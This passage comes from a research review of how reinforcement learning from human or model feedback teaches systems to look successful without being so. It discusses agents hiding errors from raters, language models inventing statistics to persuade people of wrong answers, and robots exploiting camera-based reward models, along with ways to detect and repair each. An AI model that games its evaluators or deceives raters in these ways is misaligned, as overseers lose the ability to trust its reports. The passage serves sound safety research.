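|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
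| Install CUDA, errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should install CUDA with errors shown, but training selects suppressing them because that looks better. This is deceptive inflation. In the second case, the CUDA installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But stopping leaves the log that the suspicious rater distrusts, so training selects trying the installation with errors shown. This is overjustification, because the agent does worse work to avoid looking as if it had hidden something.

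Making raters more suspicious therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. If CUDA's chance of success is above zero but below one in three, stopping is the right choice, but training won't select it however suspicious the raters are. This is because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while an attempt with errors suppressed produces it only after a failure and otherwise shows a success.

Lang and colleagues also trained agents on the choices of a simulated rater. The agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point the formula predicts. This confirms the mathematics, but the researchers designed the rater to follow the theory's assumptions, so the result is not evidence about human raters.

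### When a model of the rater's view helps

Standard RLHF treats a rater's choices as if she had seen everything. A learning system could instead model what she sees and believes, and look for returns that explain her choices given those beliefs. This can work if her other choices supply the missing information.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the agent requests a long log, which the rater dislikes reading. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the agent may have installed it or may never have tried. The system can learn only the average value of these two outcomes from the rater's judgment of this log. The average is weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. But the system can learn the value of not trying from her choices among unambiguous logs, and then use the average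 to calculate the value of a successful installation.

The CUDA example lacks that extra information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and no other log helps determine the value of either kind of success. Suppose the rater thinks the two are equally likely. If the system adds 100 to the value of success with errors suppressed and subtracts 100 from the value of success with errors shown, the average stays the same, so the system predicts the same choices by the rater. An agent trained on those values would suppress errors, and further comparisons could never prove the values wrong. Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable changes the "ambiguity". They prove that it consists of the changes to the return that some reward on individual states can produce and that average to zero under the rater's belief for every observation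 she could make.

Lang and colleagues compared the two methods in four settings, two from each example. Standard RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four. The version with a correct model of the rater's view chose the best policy in three, but in the first case in the table the agent still suppressed errors. Ambiguity also remained in the other CUDA setting, and they attribute the success there to luck. They also constructed a case in which returns that fit all the feedback lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF does.

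Using this method with real raters would require knowing their beliefs, which differ from person to person. If no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred returns. But people watching a complicated task don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of states. It may be easier to change what they see. The white lines did this for the grasping robot, and a second camera might do it elsewhere.

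### More convincing answers, not more correct ones

The best-known test with human raters is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models on two kinds of task where they could check whether the result was correct. The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

In the first task, a model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, hired online for their experience with reading and question-answering, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a given problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Each comparison used 250 questions or problems,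 and raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

Training used automatic substitutes for human judgment as the reward. For the questions, there were two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences. For the programs, raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so training rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

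| Task and source of reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

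Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions or problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of tasks can't explain why raters were more lenient there.

After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence they made up was more believable. One rater agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. Incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, even though training had not used those tests. The programs were also harder to read, so raters depended more on testing.

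The raters worked at least as hard on the programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Depending on the experiment, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors on the trained model's outputs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled raters far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

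### A dispute about the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models for the questions never received the passage, so they could score how an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The model being trained received only a short opening part of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these excerpts, and it judged that about 86% to 88% lacked enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can learn to be persuasive but has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

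They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

Chandna and colleagues raise a serious objection, but they claim somewhat more than their results support. They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, the reward hacking did not return, even though accuracy stayed close to chance, so the change of model or prompt must also have mattered. They did not repeat the human-rater tests or the programming experiment. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that experiment.

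*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues argue that cutting long texts is common in training software. They also say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long text for every answer. Their original paper did not mention this choice.

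The missing passage makes the experiment more like the grasping robot than ordinary chatbot training. In both the experiment and the robot's training, the judge that gave the reward lacked the evidence needed to tell success from failure, and training produced behaviour that looked right. The human results are still useful evidence of how people respond to such behaviour, because the raters had the full passage and still accepted more wrong answers. But they are poor evidence of how often training with an adequately informed judge has this effect.

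Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading. However, the ratings measured satisfaction, and a satisfied evaluator may not have judged the answer correct.

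## What robots learn when a camera-based judge trains them

A robot in training may make thousands of attempts, more than most laboratories can ask people to rate. Many developers therefore use a visual reward model to score them. Robots trained on these scores have learned simple tasks in under an hour. However, one robot learned to open the wrong drawer more often, while the two checks that developers usually rely on showed no problem.

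### From camera frames to a change in behaviour

*RoboReward* introduces RoboReward-8B, a model that gives a video of a whole attempt a single grade, from 1 for no progress to 5 for a completed task. Most public robot recordings show successes, so the developers had to create failed examples from them by pairing a video with an instruction it didn't satisfy or cutting the video off before the robot had finished.

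*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each frame of a recording, how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that it is complete. The team trained the model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. In a demonstration, progress can be labelled as rising from 0 to 1, but nobody knows how much progress a failed attempt had made at each moment. The team therefore also trained the model to pick the better of two recordings, because this requires knowing only which one is better. They tested how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes. The rank correlation was 0.31 with progress training alone, and 0.64 with the comparisons and failed recordings added.

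Most of the robots in these experiments use a network that turns random numbers, known as noise, into a short sequence of movements. Training can adjust this network, or leave it unchanged and learn which noise leads to high-scoring movements. The second method is quick because it selects among movements the robot can already make.

The training algorithm gets no information about which movement led to a good score. In the main experiments of *CriticHack*, each attempt has 75 decisions, and the only reward is Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame. If that probability is high, the algorithm credits decisions throughout the attempt, including the decision to reach for a particular drawer.

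This can work well. Liang and colleagues started with a policy that completed a task on a real arm 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of training on Robometer's scores, it succeeded 85% of the time. Robometer also decided when each attempt was over, so people only had to reset the scene. In *RoboReward*, a different arm learned two tasks from three sources of reward:

| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Drawer opened |
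|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gaps between RoboReward-8B and the person could be chance. The gap between RoboReward-8B and Gemini on the monkey task is less likely to be chance.

### Wrong scores during training

Gemini's mistakes help explain its poor results in training robots. It gave a 5 to the toy monkey held above the towel, and also to an attempt in which the gripper came down beside the drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed. When the researchers asked it to describe the drawer video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. It gave a 2 to an attempt that did open the drawer, and its description of that video ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. These descriptions came from a separate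 prompt, so they may not reflect how Gemini arrived at the grades, but they suggest that it filled in a typical sequence of events instead of following what happened.

When Liang and colleagues trained the same arm on scores from RoboReward-4B, the smaller RoboReward model, its success rate reached 55% instead of 85%. The model often gave the top score when the arm had picked up the wrong object. Those attempts ended early and counted as successes, so training reinforced the wrong choice.

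In a simulation, *RoboReward* compared reward models of differing accuracy and found that the more accurate ones produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. The paper concludes that accuracy on recorded attempts is a useful guide to how well a model will work in training. But the comparison measured only how often the robots succeeded, and training can raise a robot's success rate while also making one kind of failure more common.

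### More right drawers and more wrong ones

Luo and colleagues looked for this using a simulated cabinet. The robot was instructed to open the middle drawer, and it succeeded if it opened that drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm and didn't complete the task. The simulator supplied the true outcome, which the reward models never received.

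The team trained copies of one policy on different rewards and tested each copy from the same 512 starting conditions. They also ran some of the trained policies on a real arm in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one, with 120 trials per row.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
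| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |

Training on Robometer raised success in simulation by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the true outcome raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. The result held in all five Robometer runs and in three repeats.

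The policies received no further training on the real arm. Wrong-drawer failures there nearly tripled with the policies trained on Robometer, ending 14 percentage points higher than with those trained on the true outcome. The uncertainty range for that difference is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but excludes zero. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, a gain small enough to be chance.

These figures leave out attempts in which the robot opened the middle drawer and also pulled the upper one. If every attempt in which it pulled the upper drawer is counted, the increase in simulation was 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with the true outcome.

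Most of the new wrong-drawer failures replaced other kinds of failure, not successes. In a second set of runs, which began from a different policy, the team compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training on Robometer. Among attempts that had previously failed in some other way, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 former successes became wrong-drawer failures. A developer watching the success rate would have correctly concluded that the robot was improving.

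### The action without the object

To find out why the wrong drawer scored so well, Luo and colleagues had Robometer score the same recordings again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average scores for both drawers fell below 0.02, so the score depends on the action in the instruction. With "open the top drawer", recordings of an opened top drawer averaged 0.60, while recordings of an opened middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.68 they had received under the correct instruction. Robometer's scores reflected that a drawer had opened, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction.

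RoboReward-8B made the same mistake, even though its training data included videos paired with instructions naming a different object. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on recordings of the right action performed on the wrong object in the same scene. This seems sensible, but RoboReward-8B's mistake is a reason to test the approach before relying on it.

Rewording the instruction for the same task can also change the scores. In the PickPlace-Can experiment described earlier, tuning the instruction was enough to remove a VLM's false successes. Two teams that word the same task differently may therefore train their robots on different rewards.

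### Why the usual checks passed

Before training, developers usually check that the reward model separates successes from failures. Robometer passed this check with an overall AUROC of 0.850, although it barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures (0.539).

The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the initial policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures and 352 were of other kinds, mostly attempts that got nowhere. Robometer easily told successes from those other failures, with an AUROC of 0.914. Weighting the two figures by their share of the failures gives

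(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the first term would be zero, but the overall AUROC would still be 0.76.

The other usual check is whether the success rate rises during training, and it did. Wrong-drawer failures rose too, and working out how training changes the share of each outcome helps explain why.

### How training multiplies each outcome

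Let q be the share of attempts that end in a given outcome before training, p the share afterwards, and r the outcome's score. If training pursued the score alone without limit, the robot would end up producing only the highest-scoring outcome. Many methods therefore restrict how far the policy may move from where it started. Luo and colleagues analyse a standard version of this restriction, in which training maximises

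Σ p r − β Σ p ln(p/q), summed over the outcomes

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the shares haven't changed and grows as they move away from their starting values. A larger β penalizes this divergence more, so training changes the shares less.

The shares must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the best point, no such trade improves the total, which requires r − β ln(p/q) to have the same value for every outcome. Solving for p gives

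p = q × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the new shares add up to 1. Training multiplies each outcome's share by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results.

Here is an invented case with starting shares close to those in the drawer experiment and β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Multiplier | Share × multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
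| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

Successes double, and wrong-drawer failures nearly double. Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though every success in this example scores higher than every failure (an AUROC of 1), because their score is well above 0.38, the average of all attempts. With gentle training, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above that overall average.

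Training harder, with β = 0.05, leads the robot to open the right drawer in 77% of attempts and the wrong drawer in 23%, with almost no other failures. As training gets harder, the wrong drawer's share first rises and then falls, because the right drawer scores slightly higher. If the two scores were swapped, success would rise to 42% at β = 0.1 and then fall to 31% at β = 0.05, where 69% of attempts would open the wrong drawer.

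Something similar happened in separate experiments where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns. In one run with Robometer as the judge, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. A falling success rate would at least have alerted the developer.

The rule describes an idealised form of training, and real training also creates movements that the initial policy never made. To test the rule, Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial policy's 512 attempts until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The measured increases, averaged over all eight Robometer runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The predictions were right about the direction of both changes and roughly right about their size, but they underestimated the rise in wrong-drawer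 failures.

### A check to run before training

Developers can apply the rule before training because all its quantities come from the initial policy. They run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make wrong-object failures more common.

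In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other kind of attempt, so its score should be compared with the average for all attempts. Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.61 and all attempts an average of 0.32, a clear sign that training on its scores could reinforce these failures. On videos of the real arm, the averages were 0.59 and 0.10.

The stacking task was a better test because the team made its predictions first. A simulated robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by position rather than colour, so the alternative to stacking the target was stacking the decoy, and those were the two outcomes to compare. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from what Luo and colleagues call the second position.

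| Layout | Prediction for decoy stacks | Before training | After training on Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in second position | More | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy in first position | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Near-red or blue decoy in second position | No increase | 18% | 0% |

The third prediction is the least obvious. Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy much lower, and the policy learned one choice of position for both decoys, so on balance it favored the target's position. In the two layouts without a warning, the robot ended up stacking the correct cube in 88% and 84% of attempts. Training with the same reward model worked well in one layout but very badly after the two cubes had swapped places.

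The check gave the right answer in all nine sets of training runs in which the team tried it, seven times before training began. It took only 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. If there is no simulator to label the outcomes, a person can label them from video.

However, the result depends on knowing which outcomes compete. With the near-red decoy in the first position, decoy stacks scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.34 for all attempts. A developer who used the comparison from the drawer task would therefore have expected training to produce more decoy stacks, but it removed them. Luo and colleagues knew which comparison to use because they had studied how the policy chose a cube.

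Someone also has to think of a failure before they can label it. Watching the highest-scoring failures would be a reasonable way to find candidates. In the drawer runs that began from the second policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-drawer failures. But the check can't detect a failure that the initial policy never produces.

### Putting the other objects back

If the check gives a warning, training more gently only slows the problem down. Luo and colleagues also tried to correct each attempt's score by subtracting the score it received when the instruction named the other drawer. The corrected score ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes, as expected from a model whose scores depend so little on which drawer the instruction names.

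Their repair instead changes the pictures that Robometer scores. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and redraws the eight frames. If the robot pulled the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show the upper drawer back where it started and the middle one still closed, so the attempt appears to have achieved nothing. On the initial policy's attempts, the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while scores for successes hardly changed.

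In simulation, training on these scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, which is about as good as training on the true outcome. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%, and succeeded as often as before. In the stacking layout where Robometer had raised the rate of decoy stacks to 69%, the robot no longer stacked the decoy, and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%.

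The team also tested redrawing the frames without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures increased as before, so redrawing alone did not solve the problem. They then tried a cruder rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. Training with this rule reduced successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer.

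The repair needs a simulator that tracks the position of every object and can restore it. A policy trained in simulation can then move to a real robot, as it did here, but a robot that learns in a real kitchen can't redraw its camera images this way. The repair also hides every side effect on objects the task doesn't name. In the earlier example of the bottle resting against a coffee can, the new frames would show the bottle upright again, and the robot would lose no reward for knocking it over. Where such damage matters, the reward would need a separate penalty for it.

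Another option is to train a small classifier on attempts with known outcomes and use its output as the reward. In the runs that began from the second policy, this raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. But training the classifier took 384 labelled attempts at that one task, and a general reward model is appealing because it should work without them.

### Rewards that robots exploit and rewards too weak to teach

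The robots described so far started with policies that sometimes succeeded. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *SOLE-R1*, where robots started with random movements and no demonstrations, so everything they learned came from the reward model. The SOLE-R1 model writes a short explanation of what has changed since the previous moment and then estimates progress. Robots trained with its scores reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 tasks when GPT-5 was the reward model and 5 when Gemini 3 Pro was. Robots trained with Robometer or RoboReward learned almost nothing outside one group of simulated tasks.

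The multiplication rule helps explain why robots that start by acting at random are so much harder to train. If an outcome's share is zero, no multiplier can increase it. The reward model first has to correctly score small steps, such as moving towards the object.

Schroeder and colleagues sorted the failures by comparing the progress the reward model predicted with the robot's true success. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly failed because the robots exploited them, raising predicted progress while true success stayed low. When SOLE-R1 failed, predicted progress and true success were more often both low. Its scores usually indicated correctly that the robot had not succeeded, but they were too flat or too noisy to show the robot what to do next.

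A flat reward fails because it makes the multipliers almost equal. If the three scores in the drawer example were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20, success would rise from 17% to just 17.5%. Many training methods rescale the scores to enlarge small differences. That helps if the differences are real, but it enlarges noise just as much.

The training data affected the kind of failure. When the team trained a version of SOLE-R1 only on expert recordings, robots exploited it much more, because it scored scenes too highly when they merely looked close to the goal. A version that gave scores without written reasoning more often produced scores that were too flat and hardly changed after small but decisive events.

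The two problems call for different responses, but the success rate is low in both, so a developer has to compare it with the predicted score to tell them apart. If the predicted score is rising and true success is not, the robot is learning to raise the model's score without completing the task more often, and more training will make matters worse. If both stay low, the robot may need demonstrations or a more sensitive reward. This comparison misses the case in the drawer experiment, where the predicted score and true success rose together.

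The evidence is limited because the team that built SOLE-R1 also ran the comparison, and its real-robot results come from a single training run per task. The measure of apparent success uses the highest progress predicted during an attempt, so one overrated frame can exaggerate a reward model's error.

### A misread picture or a blocked view

Luo and colleagues point out that a person could label the outcomes of the drawer experiment by watching the videos, so Robometer misinterpreted evidence that was visible. In 2017, by contrast, the robot that held its hand between the camera and the object fooled its raters because they could not see the gap between the hand and the object.

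There is good recent evidence that robots exploit the judge's misreadings. The evidence covers two reward models on the drawer task, a second task and a real arm, with training on the true outcome as a comparison. Liang and colleagues also observed that RoboReward rewarded the wrong object, which suggests the same thing.

The evidence that robots learn to block the view is much weaker. The 2017 case is a single anecdote. Schroeder and colleagues list several recurring causes of wrong scores, including incomplete views that leave object positions unclear, brief events that the model missed, and objects that were only near their goal. A robot could learn to seek out incomplete views, but the list of errors doesn't show that one did.

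Robots may also block the camera's view less often now. Many start with policies that imitate people, and people demonstrating a grasp have no reason to hide it from the camera. If the initial policy never blocks the view, training cannot reinforce blocking until the robot happens to do it. This is an inference from how training reinforces behavior, and it would apply less to a robot that starts with random movements.

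Developers can find out which problem they have by showing a careful person the same frames the reward model received. If the person can tell that the attempt failed, a better model or a clearer instruction may be enough. If the person can't tell either, the judge needs another view or a measurement.

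## Adding viewpoints and looking closer

When a judge needs a better view, an evaluator can move a camera, add another, or crop the image to the relevant part. Each of these can reduce errors, but only if the new image shows the detail that determines success and the judge uses it.

### Placing cameras around the deciding fact

Where to put a camera depends on the written criterion for success. If a peg has to go in at least 20 mm, the camera must show how far it sticks out of the board. This requires a close side view that the gripper doesn't block, and a single camera position is unlikely to provide that throughout an attempt.

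A camera shows distances across its line of sight well but distances along it poorly. A second camera supplies the missing depth if it views the scene at a wide angle to the first, but adds little if the two stand next to each other. If a gap of length g lies along the first camera's line of sight, a second camera at an angle θ to the first shows it as about g sin θ long. Suppose a robot holds its hand 50 mm in front of an object, as the grasping robot of 2017 did in its deceptive pose. A second camera 10° to the side shows a gap of only 9 mm, one at 30° shows 25 mm, and one at 90° shows all 50 mm.

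The second view removes false successes in which two objects only line up in the first view. It does not help if the arm blocks both cameras or if the gap is too small to see, as when a peg stops two millimetres short and the gap is one pixel wide in the image. People can also misjudge two views, as participants in the 2016 study did when they rated grasps from a front and a side picture.

A close-up of the goal provides the missing detail. If a picture 256 pixels wide covers 10 cm around the hole instead of half a metre of table, each pixel covers 0.4 mm, and a 2 mm gap spans five pixels instead of one. But the close-up misses everything outside the frame, such as a bottle that the robot knocked over on the way. A fixed close-up also requires knowing in advance where the goal will be, which is easy for a peg board but hard for a robot that tidies a living room.

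A wrist camera moves with the gripper and can show whether the fingers closed on an object or beside it. Most evidence that this view is useful comes from robots that act on it, not from judges. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), wrist images raised the success rates of camera-only policies by 18 to 28 percentage points on three tasks, but brought no consistent gain to policies that also had touch sensors. In *SEVO* (2026), a different robot performed considerably worse with a wrist camera. *SEVO* attributes this partly to the object's surface filling the picture as the gripper approaches, which leaves few clues to where the two are relative to each other. A wrist view may also miss the goal entirely, so a judge usually needs an outside view as well.

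The final check comes after the robot has released the object and withdrawn its arm. Waiting takes a few seconds and requires no new hardware, and the gripper no longer hides the goal or holds up an object that would otherwise fall. The toy monkey earned full marks while the robot was still holding it above the towel, and a later check would have shown whether it landed there. The written criterion should state that the verdict applies to the scene after the arm withdraws, because a retreating gripper can pull the peg back out.

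A judge can still miss a peg that stands by itself but is not quite fully inserted, or a mishap that left no trace in the final scene. To catch such mishaps, the judge also needs a recording of the attempt. Hansen and Xu say this is why success detection in Gemini Robotics ER 2 now uses video, which can show a slip or a spill that snapshots miss.

If a task should end with the robot holding an object, the robot can lift its hand before the last picture. This shows whether the hand is gripping the object or is just in front of it, since an object it isn't gripping stays on the table.

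### Requiring two views to agree

Suppose a judge looks at two views separately and, from either one, accepts 20% of failures and 90% of successes. If an attempt counts as a success only when both views pass, and the errors are independent, the combined test accepts 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of failures and 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of successes. Requiring both views to pass therefore cuts false successes by four-fifths but nearly doubles missed successes, from 10% to 19%.

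Assuming that errors in the two views are independent is optimistic, because a failure that looks like a success from one side often looks like one from another. If 20% of failures look successful in one view, and 60% of those also look successful in the other, then 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% of failures pass both views.

| Rule | Failures accepted | Successes accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
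| One view | 20% | 90% | 0.85 |
| Both views must pass, independent errors | 4% | 81% | 0.885 |
| Both views must pass, overlapping errors on failures | 12% | 81% | 0.845 |
| Either view may pass, independent errors | 36% | 99% | 0.815 |

When the two views' errors overlap, the two-view rule has a slightly lower balanced accuracy than a single view, but it may still be worth using where a false success does more harm than a missed one. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the two-view rule, because successes that pass from one view probably tend to pass from the other, which would keep the pair's figure above 81%.

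A third view of the same kind would barely help. The false-success rates of 20% with one view and 12% with two are consistent with one failure in nine looking like a success from every angle, and each of the others having an independent 10% chance of looking like a success in any given view. Under those assumptions, requiring three views to agree lowers the false-success rate only from 12% to 11.2%. It also reduces the share of successes accepted to 73%, if the errors on successes are independent.

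The views should therefore fail for different reasons. Two overhead cameras both lack depth information, and the same arm blocks both. An overhead camera and a low side camera have different blind spots, and a close-up adds detail that neither has. An evaluator can measure the overlap by having the judge rule on known failures from each view separately, then counting how many of those that pass the first view also pass the second. This requires many known failures, because only those that pass the first view count toward the estimate. If 20 of 100 do, the estimate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

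Adding judges instead of views has helped little. Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of their three strongest models, all given the same recording. The vote scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best model alone, at about three times the cost. If their errors had been independent, three models of that quality would have reached about 0.82. On the assembly recordings the vote scored 0.55, below Gemini 3 Flash's score alone.

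### Grapes in the gripper and on the table

Extra views help only if the judge reconciles them. In the FailBench recording of the grapes, the robot's jaws never closed, and two of the three outside cameras showed the grapes still on the table. Gemma relied on the third, where the grapes appeared to be between the jaws, and answered "success".

When views conflict about whether two objects are touching, a clear gap in one view should outweigh apparent contact in all the others. Objects that are apart can look joined from one angle, but objects that touch can't show a clear gap between them from any angle. An evaluator could ask the judge about each view separately ("Is there a gap between the grapes and the fingers?") and reject the attempt if any view shows a gap. The judge should be allowed to answer "cannot see", so that a blocked view counts neither way. FailBench did not test this procedure,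 which would fail if the judge often reported gaps that weren't there.

A robot policy can neglect a view in a similar way. *FoveaVLA* (2026) examined π0.5, a widely used policy, when it received images from an outside camera and a wrist camera. The policy directed almost all of its image attention to the wrist view, so it could miss a target that only the outside camera showed.

### One view against several

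The best way to test whether extra views help would be to have the same person or model judge the same finished rollouts, first with one view and then with several. No one seems to have published such a test with yes-or-no verdicts, and the closest alternatives have mixed results.

Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, report single-view and multi-view success detection separately. On both, the model outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.5, and Gemini 3.0 Flash. In one example, it combines views from several cameras to decide when a blue pen is in a black pen holder. But the two test sets contain different examples, and Google DeepMind warns against comparing their scores. A higher score on one set may only mean that its attempts are easier to judge, so the results can't show what the additional cameras contributed.

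Chen ran RoboJev's starting model on the same 268 attempts by the SO-101 arm with two sets of pictures. Its balanced accuracy was 87.7% with four frames from the front camera and 88.1% with ten front frames plus the final overhead and wrist views. The prompt wording also changed, so this is not a controlled test either, but there is no sign of a large gain.

Two experiments compared camera views by training robots on the scores each view produced. Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini as reward models on ten simple simulated tasks. Robots learned best when the model saw only the outside camera, and less well when it saw the wrist view or both views. They point out that the robot's hand often blocks or fills the wrist view. *MVR* (2026) describes a method that trains simulated robots on videos from outside cameras. Adding a wrist camera changed the average success rate from 0.54 to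 0.51, a difference well within the noise. The wrist camera clearly helped on tasks decided at the point of contact, such as unplugging a peg, but did not help or slightly hurt on others. Both experiments measured how well robots learned, which depends on more than the accuracy of the verdicts.

The effect of an extra camera on a robot's policy is hard to predict. *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026) added a head-height camera to real robots with wide-angle wrist cameras, and their mean score over three tasks fell from 70.4 to 64.7. On one task, the head camera raised the score by 21 points when the wrist cameras had their widest view, lowered it by 5 and 8 points at two medium settings, and raised it by 29 points at the narrowest.

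Recordings for the missing test already exist. BotFails, the FailBench source with 144 kitchen-style attempts, has footage from a high camera and one near the table, but Navasardyan and colleagues showed the judges only the high view. Running the same judge on each camera's footage alone, and then on both, would measure how much the second view adds and how often the two mislead the judge together.

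### Cropping the picture to the goal

FailBench includes a controlled test of looking closer. A model called the localizer receives four frames and the instruction, and draws one rectangle around the region that should show whether the task succeeded. The localizer isn't told the outcome, so the rectangle can't give away the answer. The program then crops the fixed-camera images to the rectangle, leaves images from wrist and other moving cameras whole, and passes them all to the judge with the usual prompt.

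The table shows balanced accuracies with Gemini 3 Flash in both roles. The scores for full pictures differ slightly from those in the main comparison because the team ran the model again.

| Source | Rollouts | Full picture | Cropped | Change in points | Verdicts fixed | Verdicts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv (simulated) | 300 | 0.693 | 0.800 | +10.7 | 58 | 26 |
| RoboArena | 100 | 0.740 | 0.810 | +7.0 | 12 | 5 |
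| Robometer, real robots | 120 | 0.850 | 0.900 | +5.0 | 11 | 5 |
| RH20T | 300 | 0.655 | 0.701 | +4.6 | 41 | 27 |
| UR5-Fail | 139 | 0.828 | 0.857 | +2.9 | 8 | 4 |
| BotFails | 144 | 0.667 | 0.694 | +2.8 | 13 | 9 |
| REASSEMBLE (assembly) | 124 | 0.567 | 0.591 | +2.3 | 12 | 9 |
| ArmnetBench | 300 | 0.723 | 0.743 | +2.0 | 29 | 23 |
| RoboReward | 69 | 0.840 | 0.860 | +2.0 | 4 | 2 |
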